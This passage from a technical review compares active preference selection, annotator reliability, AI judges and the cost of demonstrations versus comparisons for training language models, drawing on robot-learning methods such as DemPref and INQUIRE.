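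Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a similar rule on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The rule first selects the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Across several AI judges, it had no consistent advantage over random selection. The table shows one set of results, in which GPT-5-mini compared responses for harmlessness. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven tests of general ability, in percentage points.

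| Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |

Active selection helped most when training was unstable. When Gemma 2B trained on labels from a safety reward model, its general ability fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and stayed the same with active selection. There were only three runs of each, and the large variation between the random runs suggests that only some of them collapsed. In an example of such a collapse, the model eventually gave only empty responses, while its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70 percent.

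Each round took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time, nearly three minutes, is hard to justify when an AI judge can supply labels for a fraction of a cent each, but it would matter much less if the labels came from specialists.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why uncertainty is a poor guide for DPO. Thirty open models responded to each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the responses, and an AI judge labelled the better one. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model by DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

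| How the rule picks a pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which response is better | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One response that is probably good and one that is probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always the same large and small model, with the large one assumed better | 13.7 | 10.0 |

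The rule in the second row, which is the closest to the robots' information gain, produced about as good a reward model as random selection but a clearly worse language model. A comparison between two similar responses can help in learning the reward even if neither is worth imitating, but DPO trains directly on the responses, so it benefits more from a good response paired with a much worse one. DemPref avoids this problem because it uses the answers only to learn a reward, then works out the robot's behaviour separately.

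Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the rules in the fourth and fifth rows produced better language models than training on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons. The method reduces only the number of labels, because it still has to generate all 30 responses to every prompt.

It is unclear from the last row whether labels are needed at all. That method used none and assumed that the larger model always wrote the better response. It gave the best average for the language model, but most of its lead came from a single benchmark, and the same data produced by far the worst reward model.

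Researchers are still proposing new selection rules. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that standard statistical criteria for choosing experiments do not suit preference data, and report that their own algorithms need fewer labels than existing methods. Comparisons between such methods need care, because methods with similar names can use opposite rules. In *CoAct* (2026), for example, a baseline attributed to Muldrew and colleagues picks the pairs on which the model is least certain, but the method Muldrew and colleagues proposed picks the pairs on which the model is most certain.

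### One teacher or many?

A general-purpose language model learns from many annotators, whereas a robot arm usually learns from one person. Studies cited by Melo and colleagues found that annotators agree with each other on only about 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual way of handling this disagreement, which is to treat each label as a random draw from the preferences of a population. The formula is still Bradley-Terry, but its randomness now represents differences between people as well as their mistakes.

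Suppose 70 percent of annotators always prefer short answers, 30 percent always prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. If the learner pools their labels, they look the same as labels from one unreliable person who values short answers 0.85 more than long ones but picks the long one 30 percent of the time. Estimating β from the disagreement would make every annotator look unreliable. Asking the same question again would only confirm the 70/30 split. To discover the two groups, the learner needs to know which annotator gave each label.

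The pooled reward also depends on who was hired to give feedback. Casper and colleagues note that about half of the annotators in OpenAI's 2022 work were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and about half were aged 25 to 34.

The assumption of one teacher is more reasonable when a model learns to write for a particular user. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) does this with fewer than ten demonstrations per person. Its method, DITTO, first trains the model to imitate the demonstrations by SFT. The model then generates responses, and DITTO uses DPO to train it on automatic comparisons. These rank the demonstrations above all the model's responses, and responses from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. This resembles LEOPARD's ordering, except that DITTO also ranks the model's own versions.

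In one study, 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4, and the edited emails served as demonstrations. DITTO's win rate was 12 points higher than that of SFT alone and 23.9 points higher than that of including the examples in a prompt. Shaikh and colleagues also report that DITTO needed roughly a tenth as many samples as learning from individuals' pairwise preferences. Most people can edit an email more easily than they can steer a robot arm, so demonstrations may have a larger advantage with language models than in robotics.

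### How much should each annotator count?

The robot studies estimated β by giving people a known reward and observing their choices. Developers of language models can do something similar with test questions that have trusted answers. Suppose one annotator gets 90 percent of these right and another gets 60 percent. If their errors are independent, each answer from the first multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by 9, and each answer from the second by only 1.5. Six annotators with 60 percent accuracy would then be needed to outweigh one with 90 percent, whereas two would be enough in a majority vote.

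In practice, annotators' errors are often not independent. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators can share a preference for evasive answers, and that payment per example encourages them to rush. Some also pass their work to chatbots. If six annotators consult the same chatbot, their answers amount to one opinion.

AI judges also differ in reliability. Muldrew and colleagues had two models label 50 pairs of responses twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90 percent of pairs, and GPT-3.5 for only about 60 percent. If all the pairs were equally difficult, GPT-4's β would be about three times GPT-3.5's. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

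Another test is how often a judge's labels match existing ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports this rate for several small models, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| Existing labels | Judge: Llama 3.2 3B | Judge: Gemma 3 4B | Judge: Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, labelled by people | 48.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
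| Nectar, labelled by AI | 66.7% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by AI | 54.4% | 63.4% | 71.2% |

The largest model agreed with 90 percent of Nectar's labels but did no better than guessing on the human ones, so part of its apparent accuracy may reflect preferences that AI models share. Stronger judges can do better, and Muldrew and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people about summaries at least as often as people agree with each other. Because accuracy varies with the task, no single β can describe AI feedback on every task.

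This supports routing, which sends each comparison to whichever kind of annotator is likely to be more useful. Suppose an AI judge is right on 90 percent of easy comparisons and 50 percent of hard ones, people are right on 75 percent of both, and half the comparisons are hard. The AI alone would get 70 percent right, and people alone would get 75 percent. Sending only the hard comparisons to people would get 82.5 percent right, with half the human effort of using people alone.

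*CoAct* combines human and AI labelling in a similar way. However, a router has to predict which comparisons the AI will get wrong, which is another form of the uncertainty problem that Gleave and Irving's ensembles failed to solve. Datasets such as MultiPref may help, since it records how confident the annotators were, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*.

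A different approach is to make AI judges behave more like people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges its guidelines for human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set. This may improve the labels, but it gives the learner no estimate of how reliable each judge is.

### What do demonstrations and comparisons cost?

INQUIRE's example costs make a demonstration twice as expensive as a comparison. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, collected the following prices for language models:

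| Source | Written demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |

With human annotators, a demonstration therefore costs between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as a comparison. This ratio is rough because the two human prices come from separate projects. Neither price is for specialist work. The price of feedback depends far more on who provides it than on its type, since one human comparison costs as much as about 600 from GPT-4o.

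Raghavendra and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback improves models more. They divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for SFT and preferences for DPO in different proportions, and trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best results usually came from devoting most of the budget to preferences.

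How the budget is split between demonstrations and comparisons could matter more than its size. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. The researchers then varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth to ten times the price of a comparison. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons.

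Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer without showing its steps, and DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged it from adopting a step-by-step style. Spending less than 10 percent of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised mathematics results by 15 to 20 percent.

This supports starting with a few demonstrations and then collecting many comparisons, the order that DemPref fixed in advance and INQUIRE usually chose. But a demonstration in DemPref narrows down the reward, while in these experiments it mainly teaches the model a form of response that preferences can then refine. A preference example for DPO also includes a complete good response, so it may help partly by serving as a demonstration.

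In DITTO, demonstrations were far more efficient than preferences for individual users. This seems to conflict with the other study's results, but DITTO uses fewer than ten examples, and the two studies agree for small amounts of data.

No published study appears to let a language model's learner choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a preference. Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the split between the two before each run. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a learner that does choose the format of its feedback, taking into account each format's cost and the chance that the person will respond in it, but this learner is an agent trying to avoid harmful side effects, not a language model.

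INQUIRE would be hard to apply to text, partly because it scores a request for a demonstration by considering what the person might show. The learner would have to predict what an expert might write and how each possibility would change its reward model. It would be simpler to buy a small sample of each kind of feedback, measure the improvement per dollar, and spend the next part of the budget accordingly.

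### Is feedback still scarce?

There is a good case that much of language model training no longer faces the shortage of human time that the robot methods were designed for. Pretraining has taught the model most of what it needs, so steering it takes relatively little feedback. Gleave and Irving cite a 2019 experiment in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a model to continue text in a particular style, and 88 percent of the time people preferred its output to the original model's. Oh and colleagues argue that a modern model's own responses are so varied and relevant that asking people to compare a random pair works well.

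AI feedback reduces the scarcity further. Lambert links the growth of research on AI judges to the cost of preference data. When a label costs a tenth of a cent, collecting ten times as many may be cheaper than working out which ones to collect.

Choosing comparisons carefully is more worthwhile when only specialists can judge the task. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. If each comparison required a doctor or an experienced programmer, avoiding a third of them would save far more money than the computing time for selection would cost. AI judges can't replace specialists on tasks where nobody has shown they are reliable.

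But hard tasks also make the robot methods' model of the person less accurate. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, even with unlimited time, and another in which they overlooked security flaws in code written with AI help. If everyone misses the same error, neither a lower β nor more annotators will correct it. Experts may make fewer such mistakes, but the learner would need to model which errors they miss as well as how often they make mistakes.

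The evidence suggests that feedback for general-purpose assistants is no longer scarce enough to justify the robot methods. For specialist work, the main argument for them is the cost of feedback. The two selection studies that used real human comparisons, by Gleave and Irving and by Melo and colleagues, reached different conclusions, and both used summaries that ordinary annotators could judge.
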